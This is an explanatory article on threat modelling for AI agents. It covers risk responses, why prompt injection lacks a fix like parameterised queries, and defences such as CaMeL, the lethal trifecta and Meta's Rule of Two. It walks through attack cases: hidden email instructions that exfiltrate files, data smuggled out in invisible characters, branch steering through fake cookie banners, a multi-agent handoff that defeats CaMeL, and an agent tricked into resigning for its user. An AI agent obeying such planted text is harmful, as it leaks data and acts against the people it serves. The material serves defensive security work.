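# Threat modelling for AI systems: handling threats that cannot be prevented

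## How a threat model treats a threat that cannot be prevented

Threat modelling is the practice of working out what a system must protect, who might attack it and how, and what its makers will do about each attack. The written result is a threat model. The practice comes from ordinary software engineering, where Microsoft employees did important work on it between roughly 1999 and 2012. Teams that build AI systems now use it too, and most of the method carries over, but nobody has a complete fix for a handful of attacks. A team can describe such an attack accurately and agree that it is serious without being able to rule it out, but it must still write something in the threat model where the fix would go.

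Four questions organise most threat modelling. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) lists them. The first asks what the team is working on, and the second asks what could go wrong with it. The third is "what are we going to do about it?", and the fourth is "did we do a good job?" Adam Shostack, a security consultant who once led the design of Microsoft's threat modelling tool, discourages people from rephrasing them. The third question deliberately omits the word "fix", because the right answer is sometimes to redesign the feature or manage the risk. A group of practitioners changed the fourth question in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, which asks whether we did a "good enough" job. Shostack finds that version useful for beginners but points out that "good enough" is hard to assess. It is probably the more honest wording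 for a threat that no one can eliminate, though it doesn't specify who decides what is enough.

### An assistant that reads a company's email

Suppose a company connects a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives) to its mail server and file store. When a supplier emails to query an invoice, the resulting assistant reads the message, searches the company's files for the contract, then drafts and sends an answer. Engineers call such a system an AI agent because the model's output causes actions.

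To describe what they are working on, the company's engineers would draw a diagram of the system. Course material from the University of Wisconsin–Madison lists users, active components, resources and trust boundaries as the things to include. Here the users are the employees, the components are the model, the mail server and the search tool, and the resources are the mailboxes and files. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted component. One is where mail from strangers enters the company. Another is inside the assistant, where software combines the company's standing instructions, the employee's request, the email and any files the search found into the prompt, which is the whole text the model receives at once. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats this step as a security boundary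 in its own right, because assumptions about which text to trust accumulate there without anyone enforcing them.

Microsoft also advises teams to begin with assets, the things worth protecting, before they think about attacks. The company's assets include its confidential files, its ability to send mail in its own name, and its correspondents' trust that such mail is genuine. A dishonest employee could be an attacker, but so could anyone who can email the company, which is a larger group.

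An outsider can send a message that looks like a routine enquiry but also contains, perhaps in white text on a white background, a request to find the latest price list and mail it to an outside address. The software puts the message into the prompt with everything else. The model continues the text by issuing a search and then a command to send mail, and the price list leaves the company without any employee opening an attachment or clicking a link. This is prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions in text it was only meant to process. Security researchers call it indirect when, as here, the text comes from a third party.

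### The standard responses to a risk

A threat is something that could happen. A risk also includes how likely the event is and how much it would harm the organisation's aims. This roughly matches ISO's international standard *Risk management* (2018), which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives four possible responses to a harmful risk.

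| Response | Meaning in NIST's guidance | For the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The risk lies within the organisation's tolerance; do nothing more except monitor it | Run the assistant as it is and watch its outgoing mail |
| Transfer | Share part of the consequences with another party | Insure against the cost of a leak |
| Mitigate | Reduce threats, weaknesses or impacts until the risk is acceptable | Train the model to resist planted instructions; have an employee approve mail to outside addresses |
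| Avoid | Make sure the risk does not occur | Keep outside mail away from the model, or do not build the assistant |

Risk transfer, avoidance and acceptance each have limits. Insurance pays for some of the financial loss, but NIST notes that an organisation cannot transfer the loss of its customers' trust. Avoiding a risk means giving up the value of whatever the organisation decides not to do, and NIST wants that loss counted. NIST uses "acceptance" more narrowly than everyday speech does, only for risks that already fall within a tolerance set by senior leaders. A team that does nothing about a risk far above that level has not accepted it in NIST's sense.

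Organisations can also combine these responses. According to slides from FedVTE, a US government training programme, an organisation may accept a risk after another measure has lowered it. This is the usual case for threats with no complete fix. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the institute's voluntary framework for AI risks, includes the same four options and calls for a decision on whether development or deployment should go ahead at all. It also tells organisations to consider alternatives that do not use AI, which for the email assistant might be a shared inbox and a part-time clerk.

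### What "prevent" can mean

People who argue over whether prompt injection is preventable often mean different things by "preventable". An older attack on websites illustrates the differences.

Many websites look things up in a database using a language called SQL. A carelessly written site pastes the visitor's text straight into an SQL command, for example `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Smith'`. If the visitor types `' OR 'a'='a` instead of a name, the first quotation mark ends the name early and the condition becomes true of every row, so the database returns everybody's orders. This attack is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries prevent it. The program first sends the command with a blank in it, the database works out the command's structure, and the visitor's text then fills the blank as a value. The database never treats that text as part of the command, so an attacker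 can't change the command however cleverly they write the text.

No comparable step exists for current language models. David C drew this contrast in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, after noticing that security professionals with a background in web applications kept assuming the two attacks were alike. A database engine handles commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, with no separate channel for instructions. Developers can mark the email as data, or train the model to give the company's instructions priority, but in David C's account these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that an outsider can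 trick into misusing its privileges. The strength of his claim is less clear, because he writes in some places that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and in others that it cannot be. Whether anyone has shown the stronger version by proof or test is a separate question.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by removing the class of attack. A defender can also prevent attacks by making each one less likely to work, as a spam filter does, or prevent harm by arranging that a successful attack achieves little. If the email assistant has no means of sending mail to outside addresses, a planted instruction to mail out the price list fails at the last step even when the model obeys it. (The same instruction might still spoil a summary that an employee relies on, so the protection covers that one consequence and no other.)

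The official vocabulary barely distinguishes these meanings. BCMpedia's *Risk Treatment* reproduces the definition in ISO Guide 73, which has separate entries for removing the source of a risk, changing its likelihood and changing its consequences. A note to the same definition lists mitigation, elimination, prevention and reduction as names people use for such treatments. NIST explains measures that "prevent a loss" as those that reduce its probability. A filter that stops nine hostile emails in ten therefore prevents prompt injection in NIST's sense, but not by the standard that parameterised queries set.

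NIST calculates exposure as the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it occurs. Suppose one hostile email in a thousand succeeds against the assistant, and a leak costs £200,000. The exposure is then £200 per hostile email. Better training of the model might halve the probability, and keeping the most sensitive files out of its reach might halve the loss. Either change would reduce the exposure to £100. Eliminating this class of attack would reduce it to zero, however many emails arrived. Microsoft distrusts this calculation for very large systems, because something that goes wrong once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day, and because a low result can tempt people to dismiss a severe harm as unlikely. It advises using severity to decide which risks come first, and likelihood to decide what kind of response they get.

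### AI threats commonly said to lack a complete fix

Prompt injection is the best-known case, but practitioners say something similar about several other threats.

- Prompt injection: text that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, works as an instruction. The model has no reliable way to tell the two apart.
- Jailbreaks: a user words a request so that the model produces what its developer trained it to refuse. Training makes refusal more likely, but people can phrase a request in endless ways and the developer can test only some of them.
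- Adversarial examples: an attacker alters an input, sometimes by changes that look like random noise to a person, so that the model misjudges it. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a Microsoft guide, give the case of a self-driving car that ignores a stop sign. One defence they cite does offer a mathematical guarantee, but it holds for a given network and a given test input.
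- Data poisoning and backdoors: an attacker plants material in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves, in the case of a backdoor only when a hidden trigger appears. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, a framework from the US research organisation MITRE, warn that the data a team uses as its baseline for checking may itself be incomplete or unrepresentative, in which case the checks fail.
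- Model extraction: an attacker sends a model many permitted queries and uses the answers to build a working copy. Limits on the number of queries slow this down, but a service that answers its customers gives something away with each answer.
- Theft of weights by states: the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run and alter it. A developer can make theft expensive, but an intelligence service has money and patience and may recruit an employee. Kressel and colleagues concede that their controls against insiders "cannot completely eliminate the risk".
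- Alteration of openly released weights: some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. A user can then retrain the model to drop its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

These threats lack a fix for different reasons, and those reasons affect which responses are available. Prompt injection persists because of how the model handles text, and poisoning persists largely because training sets are too big to inspect. With released weights, the developer has given up control on purpose. The company with the email assistant controls the assistant's tools, so it can limit the damage from a planted instruction. A developer has no similar control once its weights are on other people's computers, but it could have avoided the threat entirely by not releasing them.

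### Residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its responses. NIST distinguishes three related terms, which it takes from COSO, a body that publishes guidance on enterprise risk. Inherent risk is the risk before management does anything about it. Target residual risk is the amount the organisation is prepared to accept in pursuit of its aims, and actual residual risk is the amount left once the measures are in place. The actual risk should be no higher than the target. If the email assistant still leaks more than the company will tolerate after filters and approval steps, the owner of the risk should look for further controls and, if those would cost more than the assistant is worth, consider giving it up. This approach depends on estimating the actual residual risk, and it is disputed whether anyone can do that for attacks by an inventive opponent.

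NIST's AI framework defines residual risk more loosely, as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Under the framework, organisations should document these risks for those who acquire the system and for its end users. For example, the supplier of an email assistant should tell the company buying it which risks the supplier could not fix.

Microsoft says residual risk is expected in AI systems because they are non-deterministic, meaning that a model can give different outputs for the same input. It contrasts this with traditional threat modelling, which it says assumes that a team can mitigate risks completely. The contrast seems overdrawn, because NIST's general cybersecurity guidance includes a column for residual risk in its standard register. Non-determinism also cannot be the whole explanation. A model that always gave the same output for the same input would still have no separate channel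 for instructions, and an attacker who found an email that worked could rely on it to work again.

### Accepted, excluded or never considered

An outsider cannot tell why a threat is unguarded. The reason still matters within the organisation, because it determines who monitors the threat and who is accountable for the result.

An accepted threat has an owner. One definition in NIST's glossary entry *risk response* describes an "intentional and informed decision" about a risk the organisation has identified, so an organisation cannot accept a risk by failing to notice it. Older guidance from the Missouri Office of Administration goes further and requires the record to name the individual who decided to accept, avoid, limit or transfer each risk. For the email assistant, an acceptance might be an entry in the risk register, signed by the head of operations, stating that the assistant may answer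 outside mail, that a planted instruction could expose the files it can search, and that someone will review the decision in six months.

The threat remains after its owner signs to accept it. NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) notes that owners may accept some risks near the end of a fiscal quarter to reduce expenses, and treat the same risks fully when more money is available. The record therefore needs to include the reason for accepting the risk as well as the owner's name. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework* lists the actions NIST advises for its AI framework, which include marking which residual risks an organisation has accepted, transferred or only minimally mitigated.

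A threat model can exclude a threat by stating in writing what falls outside its scope. Kressel and colleagues leave fairness, equity, explainability and reliability out of their framework because they say these are not directly matters of security. Shostack encourages teams to be explicit about their perspective, so that the people building a mobile app consider threats to the app while another team looks after the servers behind it. This works if the other team exists. Marshall and colleagues describe an attack that reveals whether a given person's record was in the training data. They classify it as a privacy issue rather than a security issue, and state that the privacy side would drive any response. From the classification alone, a reader would know only that the security side was not dealing with the attack. NIST permits organisations to leave very low exposures off the risk register,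 but only under a threshold that everyone applies consistently, and it warns against omitting risks arbitrarily.

A threat model cannot record a threat that nobody has considered. The 2019 Microsoft guide was thorough for its time. It covered adversarial inputs, poisoning and model stealing, and reviewers using it were to assume that an attacker had compromised their training data. But the term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. A team that followed the guide would probably have had no entry for an email containing instructions aimed at the software reading it, and so no owner or scope statement for that threat. A team can still prepare for unknown threats in general terms, and NIST's AI framework calls for procedures to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk.

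The same threat can also fall into different categories for different parties. If the assistant's supplier excludes hostile email in its documentation and the company never reads that page, the threat the supplier excluded is one the company never considered. Microsoft's rule that every identified threat needs an explicit response plan guards against some of this. So does its advice to rethink a feature that a team cannot defend without unacceptable harm, rather than accept the risk by default.

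### Five views of what to do

Five responses are common among organisations that admit they cannot remove a threat. Some assume the attack will succeed and limit the damage it can do. Others try to lower the success rate of attacks and accept that some will succeed. Vendors sometimes exclude a class of attack from their definition of a vulnerability, so that a report of it does not oblige them to issue a fix. Developers may state which attackers and harms their defences do not cover, or withhold a system because the residual risk is too high. One organisation can combine several of these responses. The supplier of the email assistant might train its model to resist planted instructions, reject reports that show only that the model can still be fooled, and announce that its defences will not stop a hostile state. The company that buys the assistant might limit the damage by blocking mail to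 outside addresses and not connecting the assistant to the payroll.

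## Limiting the damage of an attack that succeeds

Security teams that limit damage assume that the model will eventually follow a planted instruction. They ask what the model could then do, and remove the access that would allow the most harm. David C builds his design advice for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on this assumption. If outsiders can always confuse a language model, then connecting it to a tool exposes the company to the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to that tool. For the email assistant, the engineers should consider what an attacker could do with direct access to an employee's email and file search. If the company can't accept that risk, it should change what the assistant can access.

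David C wants the main safeguards outside the model. A mail server rule that blocks mail to unknown addresses gives the same result whatever an email contains, because the server applies it without involving the model. A prompt instruction never to write to unknown addresses is much weaker, since the model may follow the attacker's instruction instead.

### Why assume that attackers will fool the model

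Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of these attacks. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he points out that 95% is a failing grade in web security, where attackers look for the other 5%. Even if a filter stops 99% of hostile emails, an attacker can easily send 100 variations. If each attempt is independent, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

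A limit on damage works even when nobody recognises the attack. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) note that adversarial examples in computer vision remain unsolved after more than a decade of research, and they expect no quick fix for language models either. They still think engineers can build a secure system around a vulnerable model. The same limits also contain ordinary mistakes. In one of their examples, an assistant with full command-line access to a computer might delete many files with no attacker involved.

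Vendors' fixes provide some practical evidence for this approach. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers showed that attackers could steal data by planting text, including ChatGPT, Slack, Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub's official connector for AI agents. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the route by which the data left, which stopped the theft without making the model harder to fool.

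Limiting a model's tools does little when the text itself is harmful, as when a user talks a model into explaining how to make a weapon. It suits prompt injection because most of the worst consequences happen through a tool that somebody chose to connect. David C also recommends that the company log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal one early.

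### Matching the model's privileges to the author of the text

David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. The rule came out of an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, a supplier who phones the company can ask about her own invoices, but she can't browse the file store or send mail in the company's name. While her email is in the prompt, the assistant should therefore only be able to look up her invoices and reply to her. An instruction planted in the email to fetch the price list fails because the search tool won't return the list in that session.

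This is a strict version of least privilege, the security principle that a component should have only the access its task requires. But companies often give the assistant an account and let it do whatever the account permits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. The guide tells security teams to verify who the agent is acting for. The NCSC rule adds a check on who wrote the text the agent is reading.

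The rule is harder to apply when a prompt mixes several people's text. If a thread contains messages from an employee, a supplier and an unknown accountant, the cautious reading is to allow the assistant to do only what all three are permitted to do. It can also be hard to tell who wrote the text, because sender addresses can be forged and a file in the company's own store may contain an outsider's text. The rule also conflicts with the task whenever an employee wants the assistant to act on a supplier's email, because the task needs both the employee's privileges and the supplier's text. Several designs resolve this conflict by separating the part of the system that reads from the part that acts.

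### Design patterns that separate reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such patterns. In all of them, untrusted text that an agent has taken in must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

- Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results.
- Plan then execute: the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text.
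- Map-reduce: a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns only a constrained answer, such as yes or no, for later steps to combine.
- Dual LLM: a privileged model with tools never sees outside text, which a quarantined model without tools reads for it.
- Code then execute: the model writes a complete program in advance, and ordinary software runs it on the outside text.
- Context minimisation: software deletes the user's own words from the prompt once they have served to choose an action, so that they can't shape the answer.

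The patterns differ in how much an attacker can still do. An action selector is immune to instructions in outside text because the model never reads any, but that also means it couldn't read a supplier's query. With a plan, the assistant can read the query, and a hostile email can't add a step such as "forward the price list". The email can still influence what goes into the steps already planned. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant replying to an attacker's email. Hidden text in the email makes the assistant search for additional sensitive information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters.

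### CaMeL

Willison (2023) proposed the Dual LLM pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. He wanted an assistant that could update his to-do list from his email, but saw that anyone who emailed him could then give it orders. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich found a gap in the pattern and built a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025) accepted the criticism in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* and called CaMeL the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

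Suppose an employee tells the email assistant: "Send the signed contract to the accountant mentioned in the supplier's last email." The privileged model sees this sentence and a description of the available tools, but no email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, along these lines:

```
email    = get_last_email(sender="supplier")
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the accountant's address", email)
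contract = find_file("signed contract")
send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. On the second line, it passes the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter stores that value under the name `address` without showing it to the privileged model.

Suppose the email contains a hidden request to send the price list as well. The request reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything, and no line of the program mentions the price list. CaMeL protects the control flow, which is the choice and order of steps, by having the privileged model finish writing the program before any outside text arrives.

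The Dual LLM pattern leaves a gap in the data flow, meaning the values that pass from one step to the next. Hidden text could cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of the accountant's. The program would then run as written and send the contract to the attacker.

CaMeL deals with this by tagging every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of information in these tags, which CaMeL's designers call capabilities: a value's sources and who may read it. Since `address` came from `email`, it inherits the email's untrusted source. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that checks the tool, the values and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy for sending mail might allow any address already in the company's contacts and ask the employee before sending to any other address, including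 the attacker's.

CaMeL's protection depends on how good its policies are. The CaMeL paper, as quoted by Willison, says that prompt injection is not fully solved, partly because users must write and maintain these policies. Willison is nervous about any scheme that depends on users doing this, because he still finds access policies hard to get right after two decades of working on application security.

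Outside text can also affect a plan by determining which branch it takes. For example, a plan might send a standard holding reply if the supplier's email is urgent and do nothing otherwise. None of the reply's wording comes from the email, so its tags show no outside influence, yet the email's author decided whether it was sent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses a formal model to show that tags which follow data but ignore such choices are not enough for some plans. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags what depended on a choice, though the formal model does not cover that mode.

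How much this matters depends on what the choice controls. Sending a holding reply is fairly harmless, but a single "yes" could also release a payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a comparable system, Microsoft's FIDES, which has an option to exempt yes-or-no values and short lists from a policy on the grounds that they can have only a bounded influence. The option was off in FIDES's own evaluation.

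### What the isolation costs, and what came after CaMeL

AgentDojo is a set of simulated tasks, such as paying bills and answering messages, in which some of the material an agent reads contains planted instructions. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design of the same name, tested CaMeL on 629 AgentDojo cases with an attack and 97 without. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw and Progent, a system that restricts an agent's tool calls to those its policy allows, each completed 59. With attacks present, CaMeL completed 195 of the 629 tasks and SecureClaw completed 356. The comparison may understate CaMeL's performance, because the testers had to adapt its released code to their set-up and were promoting a competing design.

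In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off when they tested ten defences on five models. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed. Progent reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points, and it let through 7.7% of the attacks that AutoDojo generated against GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% with no defence. ROPE, which accepts a sensitive value only if it traces back to the user, also reduced task completion by seven points or less, but several of the researchers who wrote *AutoDojo* also designed ROPE. A company can evidently recover much of the lost usefulness if it tolerates some successful attacks.

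CaMeL may reduce task completion less as models improve, even if its design stays the same. The five models in AutoDojo's main tests are small and inexpensive, and CaMeL's privileged model has the difficult task of writing a correct program without seeing the material the program will handle. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested an extended version of CaMeL with five models of differing ability. Better models tended to lose fewer completed tasks, and the loss was modest for the strongest.

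Their main finding is that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents give each other work. They set up three agents, each with this protection: a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent. A user asked them to summarise the job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but a record in the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both treated the record as untrusted data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. That agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step to its program to email the attacker.

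Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this weakness by using separate channels for instructions and data, so untrusted values never reach the receiving agent's privileged model. On their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The notification attack worked against agents that each had CaMeL, so a low average success rate on a benchmark gives little reassurance against an attacker who knows where one agent hands over to another.

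This kind of isolation is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen. They normally look at the screen after every click to decide what to do next, but a CaMeL-style planner never sees it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the planner write a branching program in advance, covering the situations it expects, such as a cookie banner or a login page. A quarantined model then looks at the screen and reports which situation applies. The plans average 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks.

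Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. They measured this on 109 tasks, apparently those that the unprotected agent had completed, and counted a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, the figure is 28%. The design's token overhead is 1.88 times the unprotected agent's usage, which seems easier to accept than the lost performance.

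The screen also gives an attacker a new way to misdirect the agent. An advertisement can imitate a cookie banner, and the agent clicks on it because nearly every plan includes a step for closing cookie banners. The click takes the agent to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried two defences, checking the page's underlying code and asking a second model, and each failed against at least one version of the attack. A policy can block mail to an unknown address, but it can't judge a click by its position on the screen, because the effect of the click depends on what is displayed there.

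CaMeL checks each tool call as it comes up, so a long task may fail near the end with its work only partly done. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, does some of the checking earlier. It examines the whole program before any of it runs and can enforce rules about order, for example that an incident team must approve before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If a program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the privileged model where the violation is and prompts it to repair the program. Because CaMeLoT overestimates what loops might do, it rejects some safe programs.

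### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A company that bought its email assistant can't rebuild it around CaMeL, but it can still decide what the assistant connects to. For this situation, Willison advises against combining three things, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find private data and send it to the attacker.

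It is easy to overlook the ways an agent can send data out. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, including one that loads an image or offers the user a link, because its address can carry stolen text. He is particularly worried about the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for plugging tools into AI agents, because it encourages people to mix tools from different suppliers. Even if each supplier has secured its own product, a user can complete the trifecta by installing two of them together.

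Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for developers. Until prompt injection can be reliably detected and refused, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously, and its actions must be approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting a file or making a booking.

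The email assistant has all three. Meta works through a similar example, and the table shows how Meta's remedies would apply to the company, the drawbacks of each, and the risks that would remain.

| Property | Where the assistant has it | How to remove it | What the company loses | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Mail from anyone who knows the address | Pass on mail only from approved senders | Answers to new customers and unfamiliar suppliers | An attacker takes over an approved supplier's account, or an outsider's text is already in the files |
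| Private data | Employees' mailboxes and the file store | Cut off both, leaving only public information | Any answer that depends on a contract or invoice | The assistant sends false promises or fraudulent mail in the company's name |
| Outward action | Sending mail | Let the assistant draft, and have an employee approve and send | Replies at night and at weekends, and some of the employee's time | A misleading summary, or a draft with a leak that the employee doesn't notice |

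Removing the private data would leave the assistant unable to answer invoice queries. Removing untrusted input might suit a firm with thirty regular suppliers and no public address. Most companies would probably do best to remove the outward action and have a person check and send each draft, which takes less time than finding the contract and writing the reply. They would also have to stop the assistant's drafts and summaries from loading images or showing live links, because either could send data out.

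The rule applies to each session, so designers can split a task between sessions. One session, with no access to files, could read a stranger's email and return only an invoice number. Software would check that the output is a number and pass it to a fresh session, which has the files but never sees the email. The stranger could still name someone else's invoice, so the second session should search only that sender's records. This design combines Meta's rule with the NCSC's principle about privileges, and it would probably handle a large share of routine queries without an employee's help.

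### Objections and replies

Critics say these designs remove what made the agent useful. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of defences, finds that most can't support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. Ma and colleagues give the typical example of a request to do everything on a to-do list at some web address. The user wants the page's contents to determine the agent's actions, so a defence that prevents this also prevents the task. These requests are also the most dangerous. With no defence, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of such cases, compared with 43.3% when the user had specified the action and its details.

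Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building narrower ones. They expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little usefulness, because users' requests rarely depend on instructions in other people's emails. That is plausible when an employee makes the request, but an assistant that answers suppliers unattended would lose more, because the supplier's email determines what it needs to look up. The company can restore some of that usefulness by listing the half-dozen things suppliers usually ask for, writing a fixed plan for each, and sending other requests to an employee. But it would have to do that work itself, and the benchmark results suggest that a ready-made system would fail at many tasks a person would consider routine.

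A second objection is that the employee who approves the drafts will stop reading them after a few hundred harmless ones. Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning among the ways its rule can fail, and Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Even a careful reader will miss data hidden in characters that don't appear on screen, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that checking a message by voice, through a watch or phone, is harder than checking it at a desk. Companies also face commercial pressure to prompt users less often. Willison records in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for its coding agent, Claude Code, on several subscription plans. In auto mode, the agent proceeds without asking the user about each step.

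Defenders of approval reply that a system should ask rarely and clearly. Under a CaMeL policy, the software wouldn't ask the employee about a reply to a known supplier. It would ask only before sending a company document to an address taken from an email, and the tags would let it show where the address came from. Software can also strip invisible characters from the draft before anyone sees it. None of these studies measured how much better people do under such conditions, so a company shouldn't treat approval as a complete barrier. It is safer to combine approval with limits that still apply when the employee clicks "yes" without looking, such as denying the system access to the payroll and the price list.

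Meta hopes that other AI systems will eventually take over some approvals. The employee would have fewer approvals to give, but another model's judgement would replace a fixed limit, and an attacker can try to fool that model too. Willison opposes using more AI to secure AI for this reason.

The third objection is that a system with only two of the properties can still do harm. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (writing as simonw, 2025) complained that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as "safe". An email assistant with no access to private data could still send customers a false notice that the company's bank details had changed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly point out that restricting email to coworkers keeps data inside the company, but a planted message could still ask a coworker to approve something or ignore a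 security alert.

Meta partly answers this objection in the rule's wording. It promises only to avoid the "highest impact consequences" and warns that less serious effects, such as false information in an answer, can still occur. One could also argue that a mailbox whose messages customers trust is a sensitive system, and that the assistant in this example therefore has all three properties and needs supervision. That reading makes the rule cover this case but also makes it less simple, because the company must now judge how much harm each tool could do instead of just counting properties. The company would have to make that judgement anyway to apply least privilege. For the email assistant, it might lead the company to bar any mention of bank details from outgoing mail, a restriction that does not follow from either the trifecta or the Rule of Two.

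## Lowering the success rate of attacks and accepting the rest

Browser agents fit badly under the Rule of Two because they read whatever page comes up, work inside accounts the user has already logged in to, and click and type as the user would. Developers who sell them mostly keep all three properties and try to make successful attacks rare. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the agent in its Atlas browser, OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company wants to keep making attacks harder until users can trust the agent as they would trust a competent colleague who knows about security.

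### The case for treating prompt injection like fraud

Companies already employ people whom a good fraudster can fool. Bookkeepers sometimes pay fake invoices, and employers respond with training, a second signature on large payments and insurance, but still let bookkeepers open the post. If a model obeys planted instructions less often than a bookkeeper falls for phishing, a company seems to have little reason to reject the model and keep the bookkeeper. That comparison requires a measured rate for bookkeepers doing the same work, which the developers don't supply.

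A low success rate also makes some attacks not worth attempting. Suppose a stolen price list is worth £1,000 to a thief, and a convincing hostile email takes £10 of effort. The attack pays only if more than one email in 100 works. If only one in 500 works, the thief loses money and will probably try someone else, even though the assistant is still vulnerable. But a rival who values the list at £50,000 would carry on, and so would a thief who has automated the writing and spends pennies on each email.

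The developer can respond faster than an employer who has to retrain staff, because one update reaches every user. OpenAI also counts on its access to the model's inner workings, its knowledge of its own defences and its computing power. But attackers benefit from scale too. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic warns that a single shared document can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker targeting particular users. A con artist has to fool each clerk separately, so the fraud comparison depends on the developer finding and blocking attacks quickly.

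Training can also reduce harms that tool restrictions don't address, such as misleading summaries and jailbreaks. A developer that wants to keep offering a model has few other ways to deal with jailbreaks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) explains that a model facing a jailbreak only has to refuse, whereas an agent facing an injection in an email must ignore the planted instruction and still use the rest of the email to finish its task. The comparison with fraud is also weaker for some jailbreaks. A bank can absorb many small losses, but a single answer that helps somebody build a weapon could do more harm than any fraud budget could cover.

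### The find-and-retrain cycle

OpenAI's cycle begins with an automated attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning. The developer rewards attempts that succeed, so the model makes similar attempts more often. For an email assistant, the cycle would run as follows.

1. The attacker writes a hostile email and submits it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs a copy of the assistant on an ordinary task with that email in the inbox, then returns a record of the assistant's reasoning and actions.
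3. The attacker uses the record to revise the email, and repeats the test several times before settling on a final version.
4. The developer trains a new version of the assistant on the attacks that beat the current one, so that it learns to ignore them and continue with the user's task.
5. Engineers use the same records to improve the monitoring, the safety instructions in the prompt and other safeguards outside the model.
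6. The developer watches for attacks by outsiders, imitates their techniques and feeds them back into the cycle.

In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI reports that its attacker can steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies human testers had missed. OpenAI's attacker can also see the agent's full reasoning, which real attackers can't because OpenAI doesn't show it to outside users.

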